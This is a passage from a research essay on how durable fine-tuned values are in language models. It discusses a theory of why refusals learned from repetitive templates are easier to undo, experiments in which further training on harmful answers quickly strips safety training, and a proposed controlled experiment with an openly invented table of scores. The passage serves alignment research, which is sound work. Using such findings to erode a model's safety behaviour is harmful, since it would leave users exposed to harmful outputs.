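To test for the third kind of shallowness, researchers train the model again, on either contrary examples or unrelated text, and track how fast the behaviour disappears. If the earlier training had changed only the model's wording, the model would lose that wording and its choices would stay the same. The test can therefore show whether new values are shallow only if the earlier training changed the model's choices.

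Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer a theory of what makes a trained behaviour easy to undo. In a simplified version with one-token responses, let s be the probability that the model responds well. Let a be its distribution over responses when it responds well, b its distribution when it responds badly, and p the distribution of the new training text. A small training step then changes s in proportion to

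s(1 − s) · [ Σ p(a − b) − s Σ a² + (1 − s) Σ b² ]

The first term in the brackets is the pull of the training text towards good or bad responses. The other two make up what the researchers call the rebound force, which depends on how concentrated the model's responses are. Suppose the model responds well 90% of the time and its bad responses are spread evenly over ten possibilities. The rebound is −0.89 if its good responses are all the same stock refusal, but only −0.08 if they are also spread evenly over ten possibilities. When the new text consists of the model's own unaltered samples, the terms cancel, which matches the earlier result that training on such samples teaches the model nothing on average.

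The theory predicts that a behaviour learned from repetitive examples will be easier to undo. To test this, Huang and colleagues taught pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B to refuse harmful requests, using four datasets that ranged from a fixed template to answers in many styles. They then trained the models on harmful answers or on ordinary instructions. Among models that were equally safe before this later training, those taught with less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when the later training used ordinary instructions. This fits the theory, although the researchers could not measure the two forces in models of this size.

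A model's own answers may be less varied than those of many human writers. If so, a behaviour learned from them could wear off sooner because of the repetition rather than the source. A fair comparison of sources should therefore match variety or at least measure it.

Further training can quickly reverse both good and bad behaviour. In another experiment, training on harmful answers quickly returned models to their original level of safety, however long the safety training had lasted. Models that had learned misconduct also lost most of it after a few steps of training on harmless data. Strong enough contrary training may undo almost any recently trained behaviour, so a durability score needs a comparison, such as the score for an unrelated habit taught with the same amount of text.

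A behaviour can also leave traces after it seems to have gone. Huang and colleagues repeated the first stage of training on models whose scores had fallen back to about where they started. The models that had originally trained for longer relearned the behaviour faster. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* found something similar with mathematics. The gap between a damaged Qwen model and the original narrowed but did not close when each could make up to 64 attempts at a problem. A durability test should therefore record how quickly retraining restores a behaviour, as well as how quickly the behaviour fades.

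The idea that on-policy training makes a behaviour harder to remove is still conjecture. In an informal exchange about models deliberately trained to misbehave, one researcher found it plausible because on-policy training seems to cause less forgetting and to carry over better, but acknowledged that neither was direct evidence. Another doubted that on-policy training differs much from training on text the model wrote under an added prompt, and cited the pirate experiment, in which training on a model's plain answers and on its pirate answers both did little harm to its abilities. That experiment can't settle the dispute, because both sets of answers were fixed in advance and it didn't measure how long the pirate talk lasted. One could also argue that on-policy training makes a behaviour easier to remove, since a behaviour that took only a small change to install will take only a small change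 to undo.

### A controlled comparison

None of these experiments taught the same value from different sources and then applied all three kinds of test. Ren and colleagues had a model rewrite human solutions to arithmetic problems, which did not teach a value. De la Fuente and Conmy compared a model's rewrites of advice about animals with GPT-4.1's, but mainly scored the attitudes the model expressed. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* proposes having the student paraphrase the teacher's text to protect the student's abilities. This paraphrasing could also separate the effect of wording from that of content.

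For a value such as privacy, the training text could be prepared as follows:

1. People or another model answer several thousand questions about privacy. These answers are the foreign text.
2. An editor reduces each answer to a note of its recommendation and reasons. The model writes its own answer from the note, without seeing the original. This is the own-model text.
3. The model paraphrases each foreign answer, keeping its argument and examples but using its own wording.
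4. Reviewers who don't know the source check that all three versions give the same advice for the same reasons, and discard any set that doesn't match.

Three copies of the same starting model then each train on one of the three versions, with the notes and instructions removed. A fourth copy trains on the foreign writer's answers to questions unrelated to privacy. If the fourth copy's privacy score rises, the test is rewarding style.

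The researchers should record the model's loss on each version before training, to confirm that the paraphrases are easier for it than the originals. They should then compare the copies twice, once after the same number of training tokens and once at the same KL divergence from the starting model. The second comparison matters because, as Shenfeld and colleagues found, forgetting depends on how far a model has moved. A single checkpoint is unlikely to meet both conditions, so the researchers would have to save many.

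The two comparisons are biased in opposite directions. With equal tokens, foreign text will probably move the model further, which gives it more opportunity to change the model's choices. At equal divergence, foreign text is at a disadvantage because much of the movement it causes is in style. If one source does better in both comparisons, the evidence for it is strong.

The test of distant situations should put the model in settings the training never mentioned, such as an office inbox or a set of medical records, and score it on what it opens, sends or deletes. The pressure test repeats these situations with an insistent manager or a disguised request. To test durability, researchers train the copies on unrelated text and then repeat the distant situations. That text should come from a writer who contributed to none of the training sets, because the starting model's own answers would pull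 every copy back towards that model's behaviour. A separate trial can use contrary examples.

The invented scores below show how one might read the results. They are the percentages of correct choices in situations far from the training data, under pressure, and after further training, in that order. The starting model scores 40, 30 and 40. Every trained copy scores 95 on questions like those in its training set.

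| Own-model text | Foreign text | Paraphrased foreign text | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 65, 70 | 75, 65, 70 | 75, 65, 70 | The source makes no difference |
| 42, 31, 41 | 75, 65, 70 | 43, 32, 41 | Unfamiliar wording does the teaching |
| 42, 31, 41 | 75, 65, 70 | 74, 64, 69 | The foreign answers contain something useful that the notes left out |
| 75, 65, 70 | 42, 31, 41 | 74, 64, 69 | Training on foreign text mostly changed style |
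| 75, 33, 70 | 75, 65, 70 | 75, 34, 70 | Familiar wording teaches a value that gives way under pressure |
| 75, 65, 45 | 75, 65, 70 | 75, 65, 46 | Familiar wording teaches a value that wears off |
| 42, 31, 41 | 42, 31, 41 | 42, 31, 41 | No version taught the value |

The second row would most clearly support treating easy text as a warning sign, but its interpretation would depend on the two comparisons. If the copy trained on foreign text led after equal tokens but not at equal divergence, the copy trained on the model's own text might have changed too little, and more training could close the gap. If the lead remained at equal divergence, more training on the same text would be less likely to help.

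In real results, chance differences between training runs could easily produce a gap of several points. With three runs per source, the lowest possible p-value from a standard two-sided permutation test is 0.1, even if every run on one source beats every run on another. With five runs per source, it is 0.008.
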